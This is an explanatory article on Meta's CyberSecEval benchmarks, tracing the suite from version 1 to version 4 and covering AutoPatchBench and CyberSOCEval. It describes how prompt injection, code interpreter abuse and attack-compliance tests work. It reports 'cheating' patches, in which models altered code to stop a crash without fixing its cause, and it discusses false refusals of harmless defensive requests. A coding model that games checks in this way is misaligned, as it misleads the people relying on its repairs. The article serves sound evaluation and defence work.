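# CyberSecEval 4: Meta's benchmarks for AI in cyber defence

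## From CyberSecEval 1 to 4: why Meta added tests of defence (2023 to April 2025)

CyberSecEval 4 is a set of open-source tests of how large language models behave in cybersecurity. A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text and computer code in response to written instructions. Meta, which develops the Llama models, announced the suite on 29 April 2025 as the fourth version of a project that began in December 2023. The earlier versions mostly measured risk, such as how often a model writes unsafe code or agrees to help an attacker. In version 4, Meta kept those tests and added two benchmarks of defensive skill. AutoPatchBench tests how well models repair vulnerable code. CyberSOCEval tests how well they do the analytical work of a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them.

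A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give every model the same tasks so they can compare models with one another or track one family of models over time. In security, the scoring rule is often the hard part, because nobody can list in advance every unsafe program a model might write. Most of the older CyberSecEval tests instead use either software that searches the model's code for known bad patterns or a second language model, called the "judge", that classifies the response as harmful or not. Both methods make mistakes, so a score depends on the scoring method as well as the model.

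CyberSecEval is part of Purple Llama, Meta's umbrella project for open tools and tests of AI safety and security. In security work, a red team attacks a system, a blue team defends it, and "purple teaming" combines the two. Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) explains that the project took this name because developers need both attack and defence to deal with the risks of generative AI. When the project launched on 7 December 2023, its two main parts were Llama Guard, a model that filters another model's inputs and outputs, and the first version of CyberSecEval.

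### Version 1: insecure code and help with attacks

Half of the first version measured how often a model suggests insecure code. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, built the Insecure Code Detector, a tool with 189 rules. Each rule matches a pattern in program text, such as a risky way of copying data in C. The rules cover eight programming languages and 50 entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of programming mistakes.

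The researchers ran the detector over open-source code to find real examples of these mistakes and turned each one into a test. In the autocomplete tests, the model receives the ten lines before the mistake and continues from there. In the instruct tests, it receives a plain-English request for code that does the same job. The detector then scans the model's code, and the model passes if the detector finds nothing.

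The other half measured compliance with requests for help in cyberattacks. Security professionals wrote sentence fragments, which the researchers combined into requests and then varied using an LLM. This produced 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten categories in MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers used judge models to assess whether each response would have helped an attacker.

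On average, seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and OpenAI GPT families suggested vulnerable code in 30% of the tests and complied with 53% of the requests for help in attacks. Models that were better at coding tended to do worse on both measures. Bhatt and colleagues suspected that a model good at learning patterns from its training data also learns the insecure ones. To explain the compliance with attack requests, they pointed to greater coding ability and possibly lighter safety training in the Code Llama models.

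The 30% figure depends on the accuracy of the detector, which Bhatt and colleagues checked by labelling 50 completions per language by hand. When the detector flagged code as insecure, it was right 96% of the time, but it caught only 79% of the insecure code. If those error rates hold across the whole test set, the true share would be nearer 36%. A model can also pass the test by writing gibberish, which contains no recognisable mistakes. The researchers therefore reported the BLEU score alongside the pass rate, to measure how closely the model's text resembles the original code. Resemblance is weak evidence that code works, a problem that later critics also raised.

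### Version 2: prompt injection and false refusals

Prompt injection is an attack in which untrusted text, such as a user's message or a document, contains instructions that override the application developer's. The day after the Purple Llama launch, Willison (2023) complained that Meta's materials mentioned prompt injection only once and described it incorrectly. Four months later, prompt injection tests were one of the main additions to the suite.

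Each test in *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) had three parts: a system prompt that set a rule, an input designed to get round it, and a question for the judge about whether the attempt worked. For example, if the rule was to keep a password secret, the question was whether the password appeared in the response. The tests covered 15 known techniques, and between 26% and 41% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model.

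The same release included tests of code interpreter abuse. A code interpreter is a tool that lets a model run the programs it writes, and a malicious user may ask the model to attack the host computer with it. Models complied with 13% to 47% of such requests. Other new tests measured whether models could exploit flaws in small programs that the researchers had generated for the purpose. Most models failed to solve these tests completely, though models that were better at coding scored higher. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that skill at exploitation might grow with general coding skill.

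The remaining addition tested whether models refuse harmless requests. A developer can bring the number of harmful answers to zero by training a model to refuse everything, but the model would then be useless. To detect this, the researchers wrote prompts that look suspicious but are harmless, many of them about routine work defending computers, and defined the false refusal rate as the percentage of these that a model refuses. Many models could answer most of these prompts while still refusing most of the dangerous ones. This was the first test in the suite to mark models down for failing to help a defender.

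### Version 3: eight risks in two groups

In July 2024, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) divided eight risks into two groups according to who would be harmed. Third parties are at risk because attackers could use a model to persuade people to compromise their own security, to get help with hacking, to carry out an attack without human involvement, or to find and exploit software flaws. The risks to application developers and their users come from weaknesses in the products built on a model: prompt injection, insecure code, interpreter abuse and compliance with attack requests.

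The new automated tests covered spear phishing, which is deception tailored to one particular person, and autonomous attacks on a computer in a closed test environment. In the phishing test, one LLM plays the attacker and another plays the victim, which makes the test easy to repeat but doesn't show how a real person would react. Human graders scored a small sample for persuasiveness on a five-point scale. Llama 3 405B, then Meta's largest model, scored 2.62, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 2.90. In 85 runs of the autonomous test, Llama 3 models could map a network but failed at every attempt to break in. Wan and colleagues had not tried more elaborate prompting or agent software, so those models might be capable of more than the test showed. They also released tests of visual prompt injection, where the hostile instruction may be in an image, but did not apply them in the paper.

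In one experiment, 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security, each spent an hour on a hacking exercise without an LLM and an hour on a similar one with Llama 3 405B. Novices completed 22% more phases with the model and experts 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. Success rates varied so much between participants that the study could have detected only a large effect. The results are therefore evidence against a large advantage for attackers from a 2024 model, but they don't show whether there was a modest one.

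Wan and colleagues remarked that defenders could use many of the same abilities to harden their own networks and code, but version 3 contained no test of a model doing so. The paper's discussion of defence is mostly about guardrails, which are separate programs, such as Llama Guard 3 and Code Shield, that catch a model's bad inputs or outputs. The following year, Meta began testing whether a model itself could do a defender's job.

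### Criticism of the insecure-code tests

Before then, outside researchers had begun to question the oldest part of the suite, its detection of insecure code. In *Rethinking CyberSecEval* (2024), Hariharan, Majid and colleagues called Meta's work a useful contribution to a young field but said its main weaknesses were in this part. They examined those weaknesses partly with LLMs, to try out using such models to criticise benchmarks.

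Groups building rival benchmarks have made more specific complaints, though they had an interest in showing that their own benchmarks were needed. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue that CyberSecEval's coding tasks have unclear and impractical specifications, and that the suite fails to assess whether code is both functional and secure. The complaint about function fits what Meta's researchers had written themselves, that the detector looks for insecure practices rather than specific vulnerabilities and that BLEU compares strings of text. *SecCodePLT* (2024) contrasts CyberSecEval's combination of static rules and an LLM judge with its own tests, some of which run the code. A static rule inspects a program's text without executing it, so it can flag a risky habit that does no harm in context, and it can miss a flaw that depends on how several parts of a program interact.

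Version 4 keeps these tests and their basic method. Bhatt and colleagues said in 2024 that they had left the insecure-code tests unchanged for version 2, and Wan and colleagues reused the version 1 collection for version 3. Meta's documentation for version 4 still lists the instruct and autocomplete tests. According to Meta's *Secure Code Benchmark* page, the Insecure Code Detector checks every response, and a BLEU score is reported beside the pass rate. Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4*, a separate implementation for the Inspect testing framework, has 1,916 tests of each kind and also scores them by matching patterns. Meta may have adjusted individual rules since 2023, but the detector's basic limits remain. Meta doesn't answer the criticism in its announcement of version 4 or in the introduction to its documentation.

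### The announcement of 29 April 2025

Meta presented version 4 alongside other security tools on the day of LlamaCon, its first event devoted to the Llama models. Meta's *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025) also introduced Llama Guard 4, which handles images as well as text, and Llama Prompt Guard 2, which detects prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety training). LlamaFirewall coordinates such guards within one application. These three tools protect AI systems from misuse, while the new benchmarks test how well AI systems protect other software.

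At the same time, Meta launched the Llama Defenders Program to give selected partners access to open, early-access and closed AI security tools. One tool, which Meta already used internally, labels an organisation's documents by sensitivity to prevent unauthorised access to confidential files or keep them out of the material an AI system can search. Two others detect AI-generated audio to help counter scams and fraud. Zendesk, Bell Canada and AT&T were working with Meta to build the audio detectors into their own systems.

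Meta gave two reasons for adding tests of defence. First, it already used AI to protect its own systems, and people in the security community had told it they wanted tools to do the same, though its post gave no figures for this demand. Second, it thought the work was important for making software more robust "as more capable AI models become available". The second reason fits Meta's earlier research, in which models that were better at coding were also better at exploiting flaws. If general progress in AI helps attackers, defenders have reason to find out how much it can help them too.

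Meta (2025) also gave a more specific reason for AutoPatchBench, writing that the lack of a standard benchmark had held back research on AI systems that repair bugs found by fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs until one makes it crash. According to its documentation, the whole suite is meant to "measure and incentivize" the development of capable tools for defenders.

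Only one of the two new benchmarks, AutoPatchBench, was available that day. Meta's post now describes the other, CyberSOCEval, which Meta built with the security company CrowdStrike, as if it had been released at the same time, and links to a research paper. In an archived copy of the original post, Meta only announced CyberSOCEval and promised to release it "soon". SecurityWeek's *Meta Releases Llama AI Open Source Protection Tools* described both benchmarks as available, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Unveils New Advances in AI Security and Privacy Protection* reported that AutoPatchBench was ready to download and that CyberSOCEval would follow in the next few weeks. CrowdStrike (2025) announced on 15 September that CyberSOCEval was available, four and a half months after Meta's original post.

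Because of this staggered release, no single paper covers all of version 4. The review *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) counts three papers in the CyberSecEval family, one for each of the first three versions. For version 4, Meta described AutoPatchBench in a post on its engineering blog, and the paper *CyberSOCEval* (2025) covers only the benchmark of the same name. Readers have no summary of one model's results across all the tests like the one Wan and colleagues gave for Llama 3.

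### Risk tests and defence tests

Meta's *Llama Protections* page describes version 4 as measuring "not only the risks, but also the defensive cybersecurity capabilities of AI systems". The table uses this distinction to set out the test families.

| Test family | Introduced in | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (instruct and autocomplete) | Version 1, December 2023 | Risk |
| Compliance with attack requests | Version 1, December 2023 | Risk |
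| False refusals | Version 2, April 2024 | Excessive caution |
| Prompt injection in text | Version 2, April 2024 | Risk |
| Code interpreter abuse | Version 2, April 2024 | Risk |
| Vulnerability exploitation | Version 2, April 2024 | Risk, through offensive skill |
| Prompt injection in images | Version 3, July 2024 | Risk |
| Spear phishing | Version 3, July 2024 | Risk, through offensive skill |
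| Autonomous attacks | Version 3, July 2024 | Risk, through offensive skill |
| AutoPatchBench | Version 4, April 2025 | Defensive skill |
| CyberSOCEval | Version 4, announced April 2025, released September 2025 | Defensive skill |

A high score is the goal on the two defensive benchmarks. On an attack test, it means the model could help someone do damage, and its developer may need to add safeguards or restrict access. A model that can barely program will fail a test of repairing code, but it will look safe on the exploitation tests and may look safe on the insecure-code tests, which is why the researchers needed BLEU as a check.

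Developers can also use a defence test to train models. They would hardly want to do this with the autonomous attack tests, because rewarding a model for success on them would produce a better attacker. Meta suggests using the tooling around AutoPatchBench's patch generator to supply a reward signal in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model receives a numerical reward for good results.

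The two kinds of skill are less distinct than they look in the table. A model must understand a flaw to repair it, and that understanding is also useful to an attacker. Bhatt and colleagues justified their exploitation tests partly by the shortage of skilled security staff, whose work an LLM might automate, so even in 2024 a rising score on those tests could be good news for some readers.

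## AutoPatchBench: testing whether AI can repair vulnerable code (from April 2025)

AutoPatchBench, the defensive benchmark that Meta released in April 2025, tests whether an AI system can repair a program that crashes. All of its crashes come from fuzzing, in which a tool called a fuzzer generates inputs and passes them to the part of the program under test through a small piece of code called a harness. The fuzzer saves any input that crashes the program, and anyone can use this "crash input" to trigger the bug again. C and C++ programs can write outside the memory set aside for them, so their crashes often point to flaws that an attacker could exploit.

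Meta illustrates the task with a short C function, `process_input`, which copies text into an eight-byte buffer (a reserved stretch of memory). It uses the function `strcpy`, which copies the whole text, however long it is. When the fuzzer supplies a long string of As, the copy runs past the end of the buffer and the program crashes. The crash report includes a stack trace, which lists the functions running at that moment. In this case, `main` had called `process_input`, which had called `strcpy`.

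Meta's fix replaces `strcpy` with `strncpy`, which takes a limit. The function now copies at most seven characters and sets the eighth to the zero byte that marks the end of a C string. Meta mentions a length check before the copy as an alternative. Either change stops the crash, but Meta's fix cuts a long input short and carries on, while a length check could reject it. The right choice depends on the rest of the program, and rerunning the crash input can't show which one is right.

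Google had already tried automatic repair on its own code. *AI-powered patching* (Keller and Nowakowski, 2024) describes a system that prompted Google's Gemini model for fixes and passed them to human reviewers. The system fixed 15% of the bugs found during unit tests by sanitizers, which are tools that detect errors such as misuse of memory while a program runs. Google's test cases were private, so other groups could not use them to compare their systems.

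### ARVO and the 136 cases

Meta took its cases from ARVO, a public dataset of bugs that Google's OSS-Fuzz service found in open-source C and C++ projects. For each bug, ARVO supplies the crash input, the developers' own fix and a way to rebuild the program with and without that fix. Rebuilding old software is hard because the packages it depends on have since changed or disappeared. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports reproducing 81% of the bugs attempted, compared with about 37% for the previous best method. The dataset held over 5,000 vulnerabilities when Meta used it and has since grown to 6,138, from 311 projects.

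Some of those crashes did not recur reliably or came without a stack trace, and ARVO had no automatic way to judge a new patch. Meta therefore kept a case only if it met these conditions:

- The developers' fix, which serves as the reference patch, changes C or C++ source code outside the fuzzing harness.
- Both the vulnerable and the fixed version build without errors, each in its own container (an isolated software environment).
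- The vulnerable version crashes every time and gives a valid stack trace.
- The fixed version no longer crashes on the crash input, and further fuzzing finds no new crashes in it.

This left 136 cases covering 11 types of crash. Meta grouped the 113 cases whose root cause lies within a single function as AutoPatchBench-Lite, for simpler tools. The filters make the tests repeatable but exclude bugs that crash a program only occasionally, which developers may find especially hard to fix.

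Meta's *AutoPatch* page in the code repository gives different totals, with 142 cases in the full set and 120 in Lite, as well as a sample of 20. It also defines Lite differently, as cases that developers could fix with one "hunk", or continuous block of changed lines. Meta explains neither difference. Its published results use the 113-case version.

Running the benchmark requires a large machine, mainly because every case needs two containers. Meta recommends about 3 terabytes of storage for the full set, 2 terabytes for Lite and half a terabyte for the sample. It also suggests 80 or more processors. The first run builds over 200 container images and may take up to a day, while later runs take a few hours.

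### How the patch generator works

Meta also released a basic patch generator as a starting point for other developers. It can change only one function, and it works as follows:

1. The generator reads the stack trace and extracts the source code of every function that appears in it.
2. It asks an LLM to identify the root cause and rewrite one of these functions in full.
3. It inserts the new function and compiles the program.
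4. If the program builds, the generator runs it on the original crash input.
5. If the build fails or the program still crashes, the generator sends the error message to the LLM and asks it to try again.

After several failures, the generator starts a new conversation so that the model doesn't stay stuck on a bad approach. In its tests, Meta limited each conversation to five steps and allowed up to ten retries.

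The generator assumes that the faulty function is in the stack trace, but often it isn't. A program can corrupt its data early and crash much later, after the function responsible has finished. The model then can't repair the cause, because the generator never shows it the relevant code. To fix this, Meta proposes using an agent, a system in which the model can take actions such as browsing the code.

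### How the benchmark checks a patch

The generator accepts any patch that builds and stops the crash. AutoPatchBench then applies two stricter tests. It fuzzes the patched program for ten minutes with the original harness to see whether other inputs still crash it. If none do, it uses differential testing, which runs the patched program and the developers' fixed version on the same inputs and compares their internal states.

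For differential testing, Meta had to decide where to compare the two repaired programs, since a model may repair a different function from the one the developers changed. Meta's script traces the chain of calls leading to each patched function and looks for the lowest common ancestor, the deepest function that both chains share. It compares the programs one level above that. Suppose `main` calls `load_file`, which calls `read_header` and then `copy_name`. If the developers repaired `read_header` and the model repaired `copy_name`, the lowest common ancestor is `load_file`. The script compares the two programs in `main`, after `load_file` has returned and both repairs have taken effect. It uses a debugger to read the arguments, return values and local variables there, and repeats this for varied inputs from the fuzzer.

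No program can decide in every case whether two other programs behave identically, so Meta used approximations. If the analysis times out on both versions, the script treats them as equivalent. It runs each input three times and ignores anything that varies, to avoid false alarms from random values. It also ignores any field containing the text "build" or "time", because identifiers generated during a build had caused false mismatches. That rule might hide a real difference, for example in a field called `timeout`. Sometimes the crash input never reaches the chosen comparison point in the developers' version, so the script has no states to compare for that input.

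### Five correct patches from 113 cases

Meta tested the generator with several LLMs on AutoPatchBench-Lite. It gave the most detail for its own Llama 4 Maverick, and had security experts compare the 44 patches that passed fuzzing with the developers' fixes.

| Check | Patches remaining | Share of 113 cases |
|---|---|---|
| The program builds and the crash input no longer crashes it | 73 | 64.6% |
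| Ten minutes of fuzzing finds no crash | 44 | 38.9% |
| Differential testing finds no difference | 12 | 10.6% |
| Security experts accept the patch | 5 | 4.4% |

Only 5 of the 73 patches that stopped the crash were correct repairs. Fuzzing caught 29 of the 68 bad ones, and differential testing caught another 32. Experts rejected the remaining seven, which had passed both checks. The checks' combined precision, the share of approved patches that were correct, was therefore 5 out of 12, or 41.7%.

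Its recall, the share of correct patches that it approved, was 5 out of 5. This is a very small sample, so a test that approved only 60% of correct patches would still get the same result about 8% of the time. The experts also didn't review the 29 patches that had failed fuzzing, so the figure is for differential testing alone. Meta also reports an accuracy of 84.1%, because the test agreed with the experts on 37 of 44 patches. This is little evidence that the test works well, since one that rejected every patch would have agreed with them on 39.

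The other models had similar results. Each produced a patch that stopped the crash in about 60% of cases, and between 5% and 11% of cases ended with a patch that passed every automatic check. Meta warned against ranking the models on these results because the confidence intervals overlapped and the study was meant only to give a baseline. The 5% to 11% rates probably overstate how many patches were correct. Llama 4 Maverick's rate fell from 10.6% to 4.4% after expert review, and Meta reported no such review for the other models.

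Some of the bad patches were what Meta called "cheating", where the model removed or altered code to prevent the crash without fixing its cause. This happened more often when the generator asked for another attempt within the same conversation. Meta found that extra attempts helped, but it was counting patches that stopped the crash, so many of the additional ones may have left the cause in place. Llama 4 Maverick produced 44 of its 73 such patches on the first attempt (the match with the 44 that survived fuzzing is a coincidence), and the total kept rising up to the tenth.

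The same problem affects reinforcement learning with the generator's tooling, because the built-in checks test only whether the patched code builds and whether the original input still crashes it. Le, Shi and Xing (2026) warn in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* that every bad patch that passes such a check teaches the model to produce more like it.

### How well the design has held up

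Later studies support Meta's decision to check more than whether a patch stops the crash. In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) checked AI patches with the tests that developers often add when they fix a bug. Across 209 vulnerabilities, over 40% of the AI patches that stopped the crash and passed the project's existing tests failed these new tests. In one case, PHP's `range()` function crashed when given a number and an array. The developers corrected how it handled mixed types. The AI patch stopped the crash by making the function return an error whenever either value wasn't a string, which broke valid calls such as `range(9.9, '0')`.

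*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, September 2026) measured how much agents' scores are inflated when a patch only has to stop the original crash. The benchmark has 213 tasks built from ARVO bugs, all chosen because the developers' fix lay outside the functions in the stack trace. A patch must stop a collection of related crash inputs, give the same final output as a correctly repaired program on harmless inputs, and pass the project's own tests. On average, 11 agents stopped the original crash in 83.1% of tasks but fully solved only 45.3%, so a crash-only check inflated their scores by a factor of 1.83.

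| Agent and model | Stopped the original crash | Passed all checks |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 45.3% |

The crash-only score also ranks agents in the wrong order. OpenHands with GPT-5 stopped far more crashes than OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but solved slightly fewer tasks.

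Shen and colleagues make two criticisms of AutoPatchBench's checks. The first is that ordinary fuzzing explores a program broadly, so it rarely finds other ways to trigger the bug under repair. In their tests, a fuzzer that started from the crash input and stayed close to its path found a median of 33 new crash inputs per bug, while ordinary fuzzing afterwards added 4. This suggests that some incomplete patches could pass Meta's ten minutes of fuzzing. The second is that differential testing may reject good patches, because two programs can reach the same result through different internal states. Meta's experts found no such case, but this is weak evidence because it rests on only five correct patches. Comparing final outputs, as PatchBench does, avoids the problem, although Shen and colleagues found that about 7% of the patches they accepted from two leading agents still left part of the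 root cause unfixed.

AutoPatchBench also uses real bugs whose fixes are public, so a model may have seen the answers in training. Shen and colleagues tested for this on SEC-bench, an earlier benchmark of real C and C++ bugs by Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025), by measuring how closely AI patches resembled the developers' fixes. About 25% of the agents' patches were similar enough to count as probably memorised. Similarity doesn't prove memorisation, since some bugs, such as a missing length check, have only a few natural repairs. For PatchBench, the researchers moved old bugs into newer versions of the software and rewrote the code around them. The share of probably memorised patches then fell to between 0% and 1.4%. Reduced memorisation may not explain the whole drop, because the new tasks were also harder and about 40% of the patches changed entirely different places from the correct fix.

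More basically, the developers' fix may itself be wrong, or ARVO may have identified the wrong change as the fix. Mei and colleagues estimate that 89.4% of the patches ARVO locates are correct. In an example from Shen and colleagues, ARVO identifies a change in Skia, a graphics library, as the fix for a memory overflow. The change only altered how the fuzzer's input was interpreted, so the old input no longer caused a crash but the bug remained. A benchmark that used this change as its reference could reject a model's correct repair for behaving differently. Meta's filters, which include fuzzing the fixed version, should remove some of these errors. Shen and colleagues went further and checked every reference patch by hand, discarding tasks where the patch missed the root cause.

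Le and colleagues also warn that ARVO includes each project's full version history, where an agent being tested could look up the later fix. Meta's generator shows the model only a few functions, so the model can't do this, but an agent free to explore the project might be able to.

### Automated patching in 2026

The best evidence of progress since Meta's case study comes from a different test set, so its percentages can't be compared directly with Meta's. From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. Experts wrote new bugs for the final, so the earlier models are unlikely to have memorised the fixes. For *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), Team Atlanta, which had competed in the challenge, tested ten combinations of agent and model on 63 of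 these bugs, in C and Java projects. The agents could explore all the code and had three attempts at each bug. The team then reviewed the patches by hand.

In the 2025 baseline, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly repaired 33 of the 63 bugs (52%). Team Atlanta took this baseline from *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). By February 2026, the best combinations of model and agent software repaired about 45 bugs (71%) and the weakest about 36 (57%). The choice of model generally mattered more than the choice of agent. Each combination ran only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

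Even so, between 20% and 40% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong, depending on the combination. Team Atlanta examined 145 of these patches and found that the most common fault was changing the program's normal behaviour, followed by fixing the symptom but not the cause. For example, some agents enlarged a buffer instead of correcting the miscalculation that made it overflow. Meta saw much the same mistakes in 2025, but they now appear in a minority of the patches that stop the crash.

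Team Atlanta also gave another AI agent several patches for the same bug and asked it to choose the best. The chosen patches were correct at least as often as those of the best single agent in the group. Three candidates gave the best average result, and adding more did not reliably help.

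## CyberSOCEval: testing malware analysis and threat intelligence (from September 2025)

Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) sort through alerts, decide which ones point to a real attack, work out what the attacker did and organise the response. CyberSOCEval, the second defensive benchmark in CyberSecEval 4, uses multiple-choice questions about real documents to test two kinds of work that support these tasks. In malware analysis, an analyst works out what a malicious program does. In threat intelligence, an analyst reads reports on attackers and their methods to decide what to look for.

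Meta's partner, CrowdStrike, sells security software and publishes research on attackers. *CyberSOCEval* has 23 authors, 13 from CrowdStrike and 10 from Meta. CrowdStrike's sandbox produced the malware logs, and the company supplied some of the threat reports.

Security experts on the team chose the two tasks because they are essential to defence and still take much skilled manual work. Organisations receive more threat reports than their analysts can read closely. Malware analysis is often done by a specialist team outside the SOC, but the SOC can learn from it what an attacker could do on an infected machine. The benchmark also filled a gap, because the security company Sophos had not released its 2024 tests of LLMs on SOC tasks, and the researchers knew of no benchmark that used malware logs.

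### 609 questions about malware

To find out what a suspicious file does, analysts often run it in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records its behaviour. The resulting log, or detonation report, lists the processes that the file started, the files it created, its network activity and much else. For CyberSOCEval, the researchers chose public malware samples that are common in attacks on businesses and ran them in CrowdStrike's Falcon Sandbox, on a 32-bit version of Windows 7. The samples belong to five categories:

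- Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key.
- Infostealers collect passwords, financial details and other sensitive data.
- Remcos is a family of remote access trojans, which give an attacker lasting control of a computer.
- EDR/AV killers disable the security software on a machine.
- Unhooking malware tampers with the "hooks" that security software uses to monitor other programs.

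The researchers used Meta's Llama 3.2 90B to draft the questions. They prompted it to act as a SOC expert with over 15 years' experience and write a hard interview question about one report and one topic, such as risk assessment or certificate analysis. They asked for around six options, several of which could be correct, and answers that followed from the report. An LLM then checked each draft, and the software discarded any that failed and tried again. Finally, security experts reviewed every question and edited it where necessary.

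The paper illustrates the format with an invented example. A short log shows signs of process injection, in which malware runs its code inside another program's process. The question is which Windows function most strongly indicates this technique, and the options include `CreateRemoteThread` and `ReadFile`. An expert could choose `CreateRemoteThread` without reading the log. If many real questions were like this, the benchmark would partly measure knowledge of Windows instead of skill at reading logs, although the instructions to the drafting model were meant to prevent that.

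All the logs come from running files on Windows. In a "fileless" attack, the intruder may instead type commands directly into a terminal. The researchers argue that a model's score should also indicate how well it can analyse these attacks, because a program can issue the same commands and leave the same traces. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They hope to add fileless attacks, data theft, Linux and mobile devices later.

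### 588 questions about threat reports

The threat intelligence questions draw on 45 reports about hacking campaigns, malware and software vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike published some of them, and the rest came from US government bodies, including the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The researchers selected reports with at least a medium level of technical detail.

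CyberSOCEval used Llama 3.2 90B and Llama 4 Maverick to generate questions in two ways. In the category-based method, a model received a report and a category, such as one phase of an attack, and wrote a question whose answer the report did not state outright. A checking step was meant to reject any question that a reader could answer by copying from the report.

In the relationship-based method, the model reduced the report to chains of connected facts. A chain might link a hacking group to the malware it used, the flaw the malware exploited and the affected industry. The model then wrote questions that required following several links and applying security knowledge. Experts reviewed the questions from both methods. They also wrote a few by hand whose answers depended entirely on a chart or picture.

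In the standard test, a model receives each report as images, one per page. A script described in Meta's *Threat Intelligence Reasoning* documentation downloads the reports and prepares the images. The researchers also tested models with text extracted from the reports, and with text and images together.

### Scoring and random guessing

The main score is exact-match accuracy, the share of questions on which a model selects all the correct options and no others. If options A, C and D are correct, a model that picks only A and C scores 0, the same as a model that picks only wrong options.

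The second measure, the Jaccard score, gives partial credit. It divides the number of options that are both chosen and correct by the number that are chosen, correct or both. Here A and C are chosen and correct, and D is correct but not chosen, so the score is 2/3. A model that picked A, C, D and E would score 3/4, because the extra option counts against it. According to Meta's *Malware Analysis* documentation, the software reports the average Jaccard score and exact-match accuracy, and separately counts responses from which it could not extract an answer.

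To find out what a model could score by luck, the researchers imagined a guesser who first decides how many options to tick, with every number equally likely, and then ticks that many at random. They assumed nine options for each malware question. The guesser has a 1/9 chance of ticking the right number. If K options are correct, there are C(9, K) different ways to tick K of the nine, and only one of them is right. The chance of an exact match is therefore:

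1/9 × 1/C(9, K)

For a question with one correct option, the chance is 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2%. With two correct options there are 36 possible pairs, so it falls to 1/9 × 1/36, or about 0.3%. About 39% of the malware questions have one correct option and 23% have two. Averaging over the whole test gives 0.63%. The same method, with six options per question, gives 1.7% for threat intelligence.

A better guessing strategy is to tick exactly one option every time. This fails on every question with several correct options, but 236 malware questions among the 608 in the calculation have only one. The strategy gets one in nine of those right, which gives 4.3% overall.

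| Guessing strategy | Malware analysis | Threat intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Tick a random number of options | 0.63% | 1.7% |
| Always tick one option | 4.3% | 5.7% |
| Always tick two options | 0.6% | 2.9% |

The paper gives 2.9% as the upper end of its range for threat intelligence, because those questions most often have two correct answers. But 201 of the 588 questions have only one, so always ticking one of six options would score 5.7%. The true figures may be somewhat higher, since many questions may have fewer options than the calculation assumes. With six options instead of nine, ticking one would score about 6.5% on the malware questions. All of these figures are far below the scores of the models tested.

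### Results in 2025

The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They finished testing before the release of Claude 4 and GPT-5, so the results are for an earlier generation of models.

Models that could read images answered 43% to 53% of the threat intelligence questions correctly. For malware analysis, the summary of the paper's November 2025 revision gives a range of 23% to 34%, but the results section still has the original 15% to 28%. By either range, the models did far better than chance but got most of the malware questions wrong. Larger and newer models tended to score higher.

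Each part has about 600 questions, so the 95% confidence interval around a score extends roughly three to four percentage points either way. A two-point gap between models is therefore weak evidence that one is better. The real uncertainty may be greater, because many questions share a report. The threat intelligence part averages 13 questions per report, and a model that misunderstands one report may get several of them wrong.

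Every model did better when it received the threat reports as text than as images, generally by 5 to 10 percentage points. Adding the images to the text made little difference and sometimes lowered the score slightly. This is partly because nearly all the questions came from the text of the reports.

Models can miss necessary information without the images. One handwritten question, for example, asked how attackers first gained access in a case involving the ChromeLoader malware, and the answer depended on a screenshot of a tweet containing malicious QR codes. All six models answered correctly from the page images alone, but only o3 did so from the text alone. Given both, o3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly. The other three failed even though they had the screenshot, perhaps because they relied too heavily on the text.

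The researchers also tested whether models needed the complete malware logs. Some logs came close to 128,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), the limit for several models. The software shortens a log by keeping only selected fields, such as processes and known attack techniques, and cutting long descriptions to 50 characters. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) reports that the shortened logs are about 32,000 tokens long.

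Most models scored a couple of points higher with the full log, but no difference was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that models mainly use a small part of the data, so an organisation with limited computing power could filter its logs first. However, they had also filtered the logs before asking Llama to write the questions. If that filter removed much of the same material, few questions could have depended on that material. An analyst investigating a new attack can't be sure which fields will matter.

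### Why reasoning models gained so little

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, had brought large improvements in mathematics and coding. The researchers were surprised not to see a similar jump on CyberSOCEval. They suggested that the models had not had enough training on security data and on examples of how experts reason about it, but they did not train a model to test this hypothesis.

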